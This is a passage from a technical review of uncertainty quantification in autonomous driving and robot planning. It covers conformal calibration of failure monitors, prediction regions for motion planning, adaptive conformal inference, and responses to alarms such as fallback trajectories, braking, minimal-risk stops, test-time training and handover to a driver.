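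The extra 1 in the formula matters when there are few runs. With 18 runs and a 5% target, the threshold would be the 19th smallest score. There are only 18 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. A 5% target requires at least 19 runs, and a 1% target requires at least 99.

Some robot experiments use too few successful runs to guarantee their target false alarm rate. FAIL-Detect, the monitor by Xu and colleagues, targets 5%, but on real robots it set each threshold from only 12 to 23 successful runs. With 12 runs, the lowest false alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/13, or 7.7%.

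### What the 5% covers

The probability of an alarm in a new successful run is at most $\delta$ if that run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent drives under the same conditions meet this requirement, but consecutive frames of one drive don't, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Calibrating on summer drives and then using the threshold in winter also violates it.

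The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs and over types of scene. If many teams each collected 99 independent runs, their actual false alarm rates would average 5%, but about nine in ten would fall between 2% and 9%. And if a tenth of all runs include a roundabout, the rate could be 32% for those runs and 2% for the rest.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that made no use of its sensors and drew a random number for each run would satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their monitor FIPER, which combines a scene score with the entropy of sampled plans. A bound on missed failures would require examples of failures, which they chose not to use.

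If engineers have recorded failures, they could apply the same procedure to those runs. With 99 failed runs, setting the threshold at the fifth smallest score would limit missed failures to 5%, provided that future failures resemble the recorded ones. This condition is harder to meet for failures than for successes, since a planner can fail in ways that nobody has recorded. The false alarm rate would depend on how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones.

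### Alarms per frame and alarms per run

An error rate is hard to interpret without a unit, such as per frame or per manoeuvre. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 5% per frame would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Many would come in clusters, but the system would still be unusable. If the frames were independent, a successful 20-second manoeuvre would almost certainly trigger at least one alarm.

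Setting the threshold for whole runs solves the problem that each run has many chances to raise a false alarm. The sorted list contains only the highest score from each run. A new run raises no alarm exactly when its highest score is below the threshold, so a 5% target now means that one successful run in 20 has at least one false alarm.

A 5% false-alarm rate per run can still be too high for a car. If each run is a 20-second stretch of driving, an hour contains 180 runs, and a 5% rate means nine false alarms an hour. Limiting them to one an hour would require a rate of 1/180 per run and at least 179 calibration runs, or about an hour of successful driving. The calibration runs must therefore last about as long in total as the promised average interval between false alarms, so a promise of one every 100 hours requires about 100 hours of successful driving.

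### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold for the whole run can delay alarms, because the normal level of a score often changes as a task proceeds. Römer and colleagues note that FIPER's scores are often lowest at the start. FIPER and FAIL-Detect can both use a threshold that follows this pattern, called a conformal band:

1. Divide the successful runs into two groups.
2. Use the first group to compute the average score $\mu(t)$ at each time step $t$.
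3. For each run in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds $\mu(t)$ at any time, measured in units of a scale $s(t)$.
4. Sort these amounts and choose a value $h$ near the top, as before.
5. Use $\mu(t) + h\,s(t)$ as the threshold at time $t$.

The scale $s(t)$ can be constant or wider at moments when successful runs normally vary more. Either way, the false alarm rate refers to whole runs, because step 3 takes the largest excess over the run.

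In an invented example, the normal score rises from 1 to 5, the constant threshold is 6 and the band lies 1.5 above the average:

| Moment | Average score of successful runs | Constant threshold | Band | Score of a failing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Middle | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| End | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |

The band raises an alarm at the start, while the constant threshold does so only at the end.

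Xu and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the constant threshold in STAC, the consistency check from Sentinel, with a band. In a task where a robot puts a square nut on a peg, the average alarm moved from step 352 to step 119. Successful attempts took 151 steps on average, so the original alarms came long after a working robot would have finished. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy improved in five and fell in three.

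Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold for FIPER. The third is a separate threshold for each time step, set without regard to how many steps a run contains:

| Threshold | Limits false alarms per run | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | 59% | 13% |
| Conformal band | yes | 72% | 16% |
| Separate for each time step | no | 91% | 35% |

FIPER's best results, including the 91% of failures caught, therefore come from the version without a guarantee. That version also raised alarms earlier, after 30% of the maximum run length on average, compared with 47% for the band.

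The two versions with a guarantee flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs, averaged over targets from 1% to 10%, while the targets themselves average 5.5%. The guarantee holds only if the test runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and many were not because they took place in changed settings. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train the scene score and to set its threshold, although their proof requires separate ones. A network tends to give lower scores to runs it has trained on, which makes the threshold too low for new runs.

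FAIL-Detect had the same problem when a real robot had to use a green towel, so Xu and colleagues set new thresholds using successful runs from the changed setting. This works only if someone has noticed the change and the robot still succeeds often enough to supply those runs.

### Prediction regions as planning constraints

Conformal prediction can also turn a forecast into a region that contains the true position with a stated probability, so that a planner can avoid that region. Networks that predict a spread for each position often get it wrong, so the spread alone does not reliably give such a region. *CCTR* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four networks that forecast the movement of other vehicles. All four were overconfident overall, but about 14% of individual predictions were underconfident. Widening every spread by the same factor to correct the overconfidence would make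 those predictions even more underconfident.

Cao and colleagues trained a small network to choose a multiplier for each prediction. This reduced the expected calibration error from about 15% to 13%, which is still large.

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, score each forecast by the distance between the predicted position of a pedestrian or vehicle and its true position in calibration recordings. For each forecast time $\tau$, the conformal procedure gives a radius $C_\tau$ such that a circle of that radius around the forecast position contains the true position with the chosen probability. If the planned path must stay at least 3 m from another car's centre and $C_\tau$ is 2 m, the planner keeps the path at least 5 m from the forecast centre.

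A path is safe only if it is safe at every time step, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted error rate among the steps. With a total of 5% and a horizon of 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%. This requires at least 399 calibration recordings. With exactly 399, the radius of the circle at each step equals the largest prediction error recorded for that step. The probability that any of the 20 circles misses the true position is then at most 5%, even if the prediction errors at different steps are related.

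Regions this cautious may leave no path, especially several seconds ahead, where forecasts are poor. Lindemann and colleagues therefore replan at every step with new forecasts, which allows smaller regions for the immediate future.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, address a different gap, the one between the path a robot plans and the path it follows. For example, a worn drivetrain can make a vehicle slower than its planner assumes. They ran plans for 100 calibration problems on the true system and recorded the largest distance between planned and actual states in each. The resulting conformal radius determines how much the planner enlarges obstacles and shrinks the goal area.

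In tests on a simulated quadcopter, about 55% of ordinary plans reached the goal without a collision. With the enlarged obstacles, the share was about 80% at a target of 30% and rose to 100% at a target of 90%. But higher targets made plans harder to find, and these percentages count only problems for which the planner found one.

The guarantee is an average over all planning problems, so this selection also affects what it means. With a target of 90%, at most 10% of all problems can involve a deviation larger than the radius. If the planner finds a plan for only half of the problems, all of these deviations could in theory occur in that half, and would then affect 20% of the plans the robot executes. Natraj and colleagues observed no such shortfall in coverage.

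### Calibrated ellipses on unfamiliar staircases

ELLIPSE, the stair-climbing system by Dong and colleagues, draws ellipses around its own waypoints. It uses isotonic recalibration rather than conformal prediction, learning from two test staircases how far its predicted distributions are from the truth. If ellipses meant to contain 90% of the true waypoints contained only 75%, and those meant to contain 97% contained 90%, the system would draw the 97% ellipse whenever the robot needed a 90% one. This method has no formal guarantee, and Dong and colleagues assume that errors during deployment will be about as large as those during calibration.

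They tested the ellipses on two other staircases and compared them with an online conformal method, which kept adjusting its regions because the researchers gave it the true waypoints. The ranges cover the five waypoints, from nearest to farthest:

| Network | Calibration | True waypoints inside the 90% ellipse | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with extra lidar views | Isotonic, with extra views | 84–92% | 0.10–0.88 m² |
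| Trained without them | Isotonic, without extra views | 49–73% | 0.06–0.69 m² |
| Trained without them | Isotonic, with extra views | 73–91% | 0.22–1.52 m² |
| Trained without them | Online conformal | 86–88% | 0.30–1.22 m² |

Coverage has to be judged together with area, because a large enough ellipse contains everything. Calibrating the weaker network with extra views improved its coverage mostly by making the ellipses two to four times as large. The network trained with extra views reached similar or better coverage with much smaller ellipses. Calibration can make a network's stated uncertainty match its actual errors more closely, but the predictions themselves must improve for the regions to be small enough to be useful on a narrow staircase.

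The online method came close to its target, but a deployed robot couldn't use it because the method needs the correct waypoints. Dong and colleagues point out that a person would have to supply these by annotating the robot's surroundings as it climbs.

### Adjusting regions as outcomes arrive

Forecasts of other road users are different, because their true positions do arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use such outcomes to widen or narrow a region without assuming exchangeability. If the target is a miss rate of $\alpha$, the method keeps a working rate $\alpha_t$ and draws a region that covers a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors. After each outcome, it updates the working rate:

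$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the target is 10%, $\gamma$ is 0.05 and past errors follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 m:

| Step | Working rate | Radius | Error of the forecast | Outcome | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
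| 1 | 10% | 1.15 m | 1.6 m | miss | 10% − 4.5% = 5.5% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 1.45 m | 0.7 m | hit | 5.5% + 0.5% = 6% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.41 m | 1.9 m | miss | 6% − 4.5% = 1.5% |

The fourth region has a radius of 2.10 m. One miss lowers the working rate as much as nine hits raise it, which keeps misses near 10% in the long run. Gibbs and Candès used a smaller $\gamma$ of 0.005 when forecasting stock market volatility, because large values make the region swing between too wide and too narrow. Their miss rate stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed regions failed badly for one of the stocks.

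Dixit and colleagues applied adaptive conformal prediction to motion planning, where a forecast can't be checked until the time it predicts has passed. A car that makes ten four-second forecasts a second will make 40 of them before it can correct for a miss in the first. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses adaptive prediction regions in shields, which keep a planner from choosing unsafe actions.

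*CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2025) combines late correction with a spread that depends on the scene. One part of the system predicts a spread $\sigma$ for each vehicle's path, and another multiplies it by a factor $q$, which rises when the true path has fallen outside recent regions too often. A vehicle that is hard to predict therefore gets a wider region before any miss occurs. Adding the system to five existing forecasters reduced the predicted uncertainty by 25% on average and improved accuracy by 7%. These tests used recorded data, in which the true path is available as soon as the software needs it.

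### What a long-run guarantee leaves out

Gibbs and Candès prove that, after $T$ steps, the observed miss rate $m_T$ differs from the target by a limited amount:

$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $A$ is the starting rate $\alpha_1$ or $1-\alpha_1$, whichever is larger.

The result holds however the data change. With a starting rate of 10% and $\gamma = 0.005$, the limit is 181 divided by the number of steps. It falls to one percentage point after 18,100 steps, which is about half an hour at ten steps a second. An unprotected left turn takes only a few seconds, which is too short for the limit to constrain the error rate.

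The bound also doesn't restrict when the misses occur. A region that covered everything for 54 minutes of each hour and nothing for the other six would have a miss rate of exactly 10%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly calls average coverage over a stream of data a weaker guarantee than the one for exchangeable data.

Misses are likely to cluster in difficult moments, because easy driving shrinks the region. Suppose a car spends a minute on a quiet motorway, none of its 600 forecasts miss, and it then reaches a busy junction. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the working rate will have climbed from 10% to 40%, so the region at the junction has a radius of 0.46 m instead of the 1.15 m it would have at 10%. Basing the region only on recent errors wouldn't help, since the recent motorway errors are small too. Separate working rates for motorways and junctions would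 avoid this problem, but each would be updated from fewer outcomes.

Xu and colleagues suggest that adaptive methods could also adjust the alarm threshold of a failure monitor. However, it is hard to tell which alarms were false, because if a robot stops after an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. The outcomes most important for correcting the threshold are therefore missing.

### When the planner changes how others drive

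Some shifts come from the planner itself. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions don't change how other road users move. They consider this approximately true if the car drives conservatively, but it is doubtful in an unprotected left turn, where oncoming drivers respond to a car that pulls out. Calibration recordings of a car that waited don't contain those responses.

Recalibrating on recordings made while the planner drives doesn't fully solve this. The new regions change the car's plans, and other drivers may react differently to those plans, so the recordings are out of date as soon as the planner uses the new regions. For example, smaller regions may make the car drive more aggressively, which provokes stronger reactions and larger forecast errors.

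Another remedy, which Gibbs and Candès describe in their review of earlier work, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. It would work if the only change were that the car met more junctions than before. But it requires the relationship between a scene and its outcome to stay the same, and that relationship changes when drivers react to a new plan.

Robust conformal prediction instead allows for any shift up to a chosen size $\rho$, often measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the theory of velocity-field disagreement. Suppose a region misses with probability $a$ under calibration conditions and $b$ after the shift. The two probabilities must then satisfy

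$$b\ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a} \le \rho$$

To keep $b$ at or below 10%, engineers calibrate for a smaller $a$. With the same exponential errors as before, the radius grows as follows:

| Allowed shift $\rho$ | Calibrate for a miss rate of | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.15 m |
| 0.02 | 5% | 1.50 m |
| 0.14 | 1% | 2.30 m |

These are small shifts. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by a fifth of its standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.02, and moving it by about half gives 0.14. A driver who brakes hard instead of holding speed could easily cause a larger shift. The guarantee also depends on how well $\rho$ is chosen, and calibration data alone can't show how strongly drivers will react to a plan that nobody has tried.

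Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, tries to apply this caution only where it is needed. The system checks whether each road user's behaviour still fits the calibration data. It gives ordinary regions to those whose behaviour fits and larger, robust regions to the others, basing $\rho$ on an estimate of the shift that it makes while driving. Prashar reports safer and less conservative driving in a traffic simulator. But the system enlarges another driver's region only after that driver behaves unusually, so the region may be too small when the driver first reacts to a bold plan.

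## What the vehicle or robot does when uncertainty is high

An alarm makes a car safer only if the car then does something better than following its plan. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that an uncertainty measure gets its meaning from how the rest of the system uses it. They start from a requirement on the whole system:

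$$P(C(u) > c) < \alpha$$

Here $u$ is the control command that the system finally issues, $C(u)$ is its cost, and the designer chooses the limits $c$ and $\alpha$. A system with an excellent failure detector can still violate this requirement if it responds poorly to alarms.

How accurate an alarm has to be depends on the response. Suppose a response saves an amount $B$ when the plan would have failed, and costs an amount $K$ when the plan was fine. It pays off on average if the probability of failure, given the alarm, exceeds

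$$p^* = \frac{K}{B+K}$$

If a full stop prevents 100 units of harm when needed and causes 25 when needless, the break-even probability $p^*$ is 20%. If easing off the accelerator prevents 50 units and causes 2, $p^*$ is about 4%. An alarm that is right 10% of the time would justify easing off but not stopping.

### Replacing the plan with a stored one

Sima and colleagues tested a fallback layer, a common safeguard in industry, on the scoring planner Hydra-MDP. They computed the average PDM score of each of the planner's 8,192 trajectories and kept the best 20. When the uncertainty score exceeded its threshold, the fallback layer replaced the planner's choice with the closest of these 20. Trajectories that do well on average across thousands of different scenes tend to be very cautious.

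The results on NAVSIM were as follows. The second column is the share of frames that each score flagged in the separate failure detection test, worked out from its published recall and accuracy:

| Uncertainty score | Frames flagged in detection test | Progress with fallback | PDM score with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | – | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Full Entropy | 33% | 13.2 | 65.9 |
| Semantic Entropy | 32% | 10.4 | 65.3 |
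| Cluster Entropy | 30% | 8.2 | 64.2 |
| KL divergence | 29% | 9.6 | 63.1 |

The fallback made the plans safer. With Cluster Entropy, it removed roughly four-fifths of the violations, raising the collision subscore from 98.4 to 99.7 and the drivable-area subscore from 97.8 to 99.5. But a car that stands still and is otherwise perfect gets a PDM score of $(0 + 5 + 2)/12$, or 58%, and the total scores with the fallback are only 5 to 8 points higher.

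The same figure helps explain how a better detector can lower the total score. Replacing a failed plan with a stationary one raises its score from 0 to 58, while replacing a good plan that would have scored 95 loses 37 points. Replacement therefore breaks even when $37/95$, or 39%, of alarms are for plans that would have failed. Cluster Entropy's precision was about 32%, so each alarm would lose about 7 points on average. Raising more alarms at this precision would catch more failures but lower the total.

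Sima and colleagues likewise say that Cluster Entropy scored below Semantic Entropy here because it triggered the fallback most often. Their detection results don't fit this explanation, since Cluster Entropy flagged fewer frames than Semantic Entropy in that test. Average progress also fell by 78 points, and a replaced plan can lose at most all of its progress, so the fallback must have replaced at least 78% of plans, far more than 30%. The paper does not explain the difference.

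The PDM score is a poor guide to whether a fallback is worthwhile, because it treats a needless stop as almost half as bad as a crash. If a crash were a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the break-even precision would be 0.1%. NAVSIM also overstates the harm of a needless stop by making the car follow the stored plan for four seconds, whereas a real car could return to normal driving at its next replan. But it leaves out one of the main dangers of stopping in traffic, because it doesn't penalize a stationary car when another vehicle hits it.

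### Braking after a collision alarm

Xiong and colleagues tested a simpler response in closed loop. They attached RiskMonitor, their network that predicts close approaches, to the planner UniAD in the NeuroNCAP simulator. UniAD already had a correction step that moves its plan away from predicted obstacles. They ran each of 20 combinations of scene and scenario 50 times.

The braking rule had one threshold, chosen on scenes separate from the test scenes to maximize the difference between the share of dangerous moments flagged and the share of safe moments flagged. The car began braking at the first alarm and kept braking until the end of the run. The controller decelerates the car at up to 6 m/s² and brakes more gently below 4 m/s, so a stop from 15 m/s takes about 20 m.

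The share of runs that ended in a collision was:

| Scenario | No monitor | Overlap rule | RiskMonitor-T (tokens only) | RiskMonitor-G (with geometry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The overlap rule, which checks the plan against UniAD's own forecasts, did nearly as well as RiskMonitor-G except with oncoming vehicles, where it prevented very few collisions and both trained networks prevented many more. Xiong and colleagues point out that a fast oncoming vehicle leaves little time to brake, so an early alarm matters most here. Even with the best monitor, 44% of these runs ended in a collision. Braking in a straight line may be the wrong response to a vehicle coming head-on.

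The test can't measure how much the alarms would disrupt ordinary driving. Every NeuroNCAP scenario puts the car in danger, so stopping is nearly always a good idea. Without a monitor, the car crashed in almost two-thirds of runs. (The researchers measured precision on a separate dataset, which they balanced so that half the samples were positive. With equal numbers of runs per scenario, as in the braking test, about 60% would be positive.) A car that braked at the start of every run, without any monitor, might also avoid most of the stationary obstacles, but the paper does not include this comparison.

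On the scenes used to set its thresholds, RiskMonitor-G flagged between 6% and 20% of safe moments. At two checks a second, the same rates in ordinary driving would produce between 440 and 1,400 false alarms an hour. If the car never releases the brake once it brakes, the first false alarm would end the trip. False alarms may be much rarer on a quiet road, where safe moments are probably easier to recognise than in a scenario designed to cause a crash, but they would have to be hundreds of times rarer to be tolerable.

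The earlier braking test with EnDfuser, on longer CARLA routes that include uneventful driving, showed no clear benefit. Xiong and colleagues suggest calibrating the predicted risk and braking more gently when that risk is less certain. A false alarm would then do less harm, so the car could respond to weaker evidence.

### Stopping only when no candidate passes

The planner in *ExecDiffuser* stops much more selectively. It generates two, four or eight candidate trajectories by diffusion and checks each one against the map and forecasts of other road users. If any pass, a trained network chooses among them. If none pass, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop that follows fixed rules.

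A candidate fails if more than 5% of the area the car would cover is off the road, or if the car would come too close to a forecast road user within the next three seconds. To allow for forecast errors, the software enlarges each road user's outline by

$$\min(0.80,\; 0.15 + 0.50\,\sigma) \text{ metres}$$

where $\sigma$ is the predicted uncertainty of the forecast. With a $\sigma$ of 0.4 m the margin is 35 cm. The margin stops growing at 80 cm, which it reaches when $\sigma$ is 1.3 m, so the check treats a very uncertain forecast no more cautiously than a moderately uncertain one.

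To find out when a stop was needed, the researchers copied the state of the simulation and ran every candidate from there for eight seconds. They compared three kinds of forecast:

| Forecast of other road users | Needed stops detected | Bad candidates accepted | Good candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 66.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Neural network | 79.1% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Neural network with uncertainty | 87.6% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

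Adding uncertainty to the same neural forecasts raised detection by 8.5 percentage points but also slightly increased the rejection of good candidates. The car carried out the stopping manoeuvre in 0.68% of planning cycles and did so needlessly in 0.02%, so about 97% of its stops were justified by the researchers' criterion.

This precision explains why stopping did not ruin the driving score, as it had in the NAVSIM fallback test. With the manoeuvre enabled, the score in reactive simulation rose from 86.8 to 87.1 and the collision subscore from 99.7 to 100. The planner usually didn't have to stop, because it still had a good candidate left after rejecting a bad one.

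The stop is also gentle, with a target deceleration of 3 m/s² that builds up over a second. At that rate, stopping from 15 m/s takes about 45 m, more than twice the distance in NeuroNCAP. The controller can brake at up to 6 m/s² if necessary. A comfortable stop therefore depends on detecting early that no candidate is safe.

The weak point is junctions with a blocked view, where the share of bad candidates accepted rose from 2.7% to 5.1%. Of the bad candidates accepted there, 14% brought the time to collision below one second, compared with 5% over all scenes. The sample is small, at 906 moments. If the 5.1% is a share of those moments, that is about 47 cases, of which about seven came within a second of a collision and one ended in a collision.

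*ExecDiffuser* attributes these errors to the forecasts. A wider margin around known road users gives no protection from a cyclist hidden behind a parked lorry, because the software hasn't detected the cyclist and has no outline to enlarge. A human driver slows down near the lorry because someone might be behind it. To do the same, the planner would need a check on the hidden area itself.

### Updating the planner during the drive

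Sima and colleagues propose changing the planner instead of overruling it. Their system, Centaur, adjusts Hydra-MDP's weights on the road to reduce its Cluster Entropy, which is high when the planner's scores are divided among several directions. This is a form of test-time training:

1. For each frame, the software computes the Cluster Entropy $H$ from the planner's scores.
2. It computes the gradient of $H$, which gives the effect on $H$ of a small change in each weight. This covers only the weights that score trajectories. Those that process images and lidar stay fixed.
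3. It stores the gradient in a buffer that holds the four most recent ones.
4. Before choosing the next plan, it averages the gradients in the buffer and takes one small step in the opposite direction:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial \theta}$$

5. The planner scores the trajectories with the new weights $\theta'$, and the car follows the best one.

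The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.0001. No step needs a recorded outcome. All the gradients come from earlier frames, so a second processor could compute them while the planner works on the current frame.

To see what the update favours, imagine changing the total score $S_a$ of each direction directly, instead of through the weights. With $q_a$ as that direction's share of all the scores, the step that reduces entropy fastest changes $S_a$ in proportion to

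$$\ln q_a + H$$

This is positive only for directions whose share exceeds $e^{-H}$. Suppose "slight left" has 50% of the total, "forward" has 35% and the other three directions have 5% each. The entropy is 1.16, so the cutoff is 31%. The update raises "slight left" about four times as strongly as "forward" and lowers the rest.

The update strengthens whichever direction already has the most support, regardless of whether that direction is safe. This helps when the planner's top choice is an isolated high score, as at the roundabout where Hydra-MDP chose a path into oncoming traffic. After the update, the planner turned slightly right and avoided the collision. But if most of the support is for a dangerous direction, the update makes the planner more confident in that direction.

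On NAVSIM, the benefits outweighed the harm:

| Score that the update reduces | Time-to-collision subscore | Progress | PDM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 93.9 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| KL divergence | 94.4 | 86.0 | 91.5 |
| Full Entropy | 97.1 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| Semantic Entropy | 97.1 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| Cluster Entropy | 98.0 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Centaur closed about half of the gap to the human driver while losing almost no progress. The advantage of its Cluster Entropy over the other entropy scores is less certain. Sima and colleagues trained each system three times and submitted it to the official leaderboard, which uses a slightly different version of the metric. Cluster Entropy averaged 92.1 (standard deviation 0.3) and Semantic Entropy averaged 91.9 (standard deviation 0.2), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

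An improvement from test-time training also doesn't prove that the score detects failures. KL divergence was the weakest detector of the four but still added 1.2 points. On the planner TransFuser, an evidential score that ranked failures worse than chance raised the PDM score from 83.4 to 84.2. Some of the benefit may come from making the scores more consistent across similar trajectories, regardless of which measure is used.

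Sima and colleagues also built a test set called navsafe, with 229 difficult frames. Centaur scored 74.1 overall, compared with 56.5 for Hydra-MDP. The biggest gain was at roundabouts, from 32.6 to 76.5, though there were only seven of them. On 28 unprotected left turns, the score rose from 64.9 to 73.6. In 11 scenes where the car had to yield, for example to pedestrians, it fell from 71.6 to 59.3.

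The way these frames were selected probably exaggerates the gain. The researchers found difficult scenes by sorting recordings by Hydra-MDP's performance, so the set likely contains many of that planner's mistakes, and almost any change to the planner would correct some of them. The drop in yielding scenes comes from too small a sample to be conclusive, but it is important to check whether the car becomes more confident about driving on when it should yield.

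Correcting the trajectory instead of the weights has given mixed results. In the original NeuroNCAP tests, which use scenarios built around an imminent crash, UniAD's correction step reduced its collision rate from 88.6% to 68.7%. On NAVSIM, which covers more typical driving, the same kind of step lowered UniAD's PDM score from 83.4 to 75.2 and worsened the collision, drivable-area and progress subscores.

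Test-time training also takes time. Hydra-MDP took 244 ms per frame on a high-end graphics card, and updating it with Semantic Entropy increased this to about 312 ms. Updating only when entropy was high cut the average to 280 ms but lowered the PDM score by half a point.

A bigger concern is that nobody has tested Centaur in closed loop, which Sima and colleagues list as a limitation. On the road, an update that favoured the wrong direction would affect where the car went next, and therefore which frames were used for later updates. Changing the weights also makes alarm thresholds and error predictors less reliable, because engineers set them up for a frozen planner.

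### Switching to another plan

A car already replans several times a second, so replanning in response to an uncertainty alarm helps only if the new plan is different in a useful way. Many robots commit to a longer sequence of actions, and an alarm can be a reason to abandon that sequence early.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, tested a robot system called VINE. Before the robot moves, VINE builds a tree of possible subgoals, such as pushing a box aside or lifting it onto the table. It estimates each branch's chance of success from recordings of successful and failed attempts, then follows the best branch. An added monitor measures the variance of the planned actions. When the variance is high, the monitor lowers the current branch's score, and the robot switches to the next best branch.

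In a simulated task, the robot had to put an object into a drawer that already contained an obstacle of an unfamiliar colour or type. Switching raised the success rate from 67.5% to 74.0% without further training. In one attempt, the robot began to push a box aside, but its uncertainty rose and it put the box on the table instead.

Park and colleagues did not compare switching based on the uncertainty score with switching at fixed or random moments, so the result doesn't show how much the score contributed. Trying again with another method may help no matter what triggers the switch. They also had to set the monitor's threshold by hand for the task.

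The idea of having an alternative ready carries over to driving. In another of its tasks, VINE took 24 to 33 seconds for planning and execution steps, depending on how many branches it considered, so replanning from scratch would be slow. Ranking the alternatives beforehand makes switching quick. A scoring planner already has a ranked list, but the second-best trajectory is often nearly identical to the best, so the planner would have to choose a different kind of maneuver, such as waiting instead of turning.

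### Handing over to a person

Asking a person to take over works only if the warning comes early enough, because a driver who has been looking away needs time to look up, understand the traffic and decide what to do.

Regulators have allowed much more time for a driver to take over than the two seconds in Hecker and colleagues' failure predictor. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Under its original 2020 version, a car that is about to reach the limits of its system must ask the driver to take over, and keep driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It slows down in its lane, with a target deceleration of at most 4 m/s², and stops with its hazard lights on. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve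 by itself instead of handing over.

Most scores that predict failed plans can't give ten seconds of warning. RiskMonitor predicts three seconds ahead, and a NAVSIM plan lasts four. At 15 m/s, a car covers 45 m in three seconds and 150 m in ten. If a monitor detects that the current plan leads to a collision, the car has to respond before a person could.

Handover is better suited to problems that develop slowly. Thickening fog may raise a scene's unfamiliarity score long before any plan fails, and a map can show that the motorway is about to end. These warnings still need a low false alarm rate, or drivers will soon learn to ignore them.

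A driverless car has to reach a safe position before asking for help. The same order works for a robot arm, which can often hold still while it waits for a person. A car can stop safely only in some places, so it may have to keep following an uncertain plan until it has left a junction or reached the side of the road.
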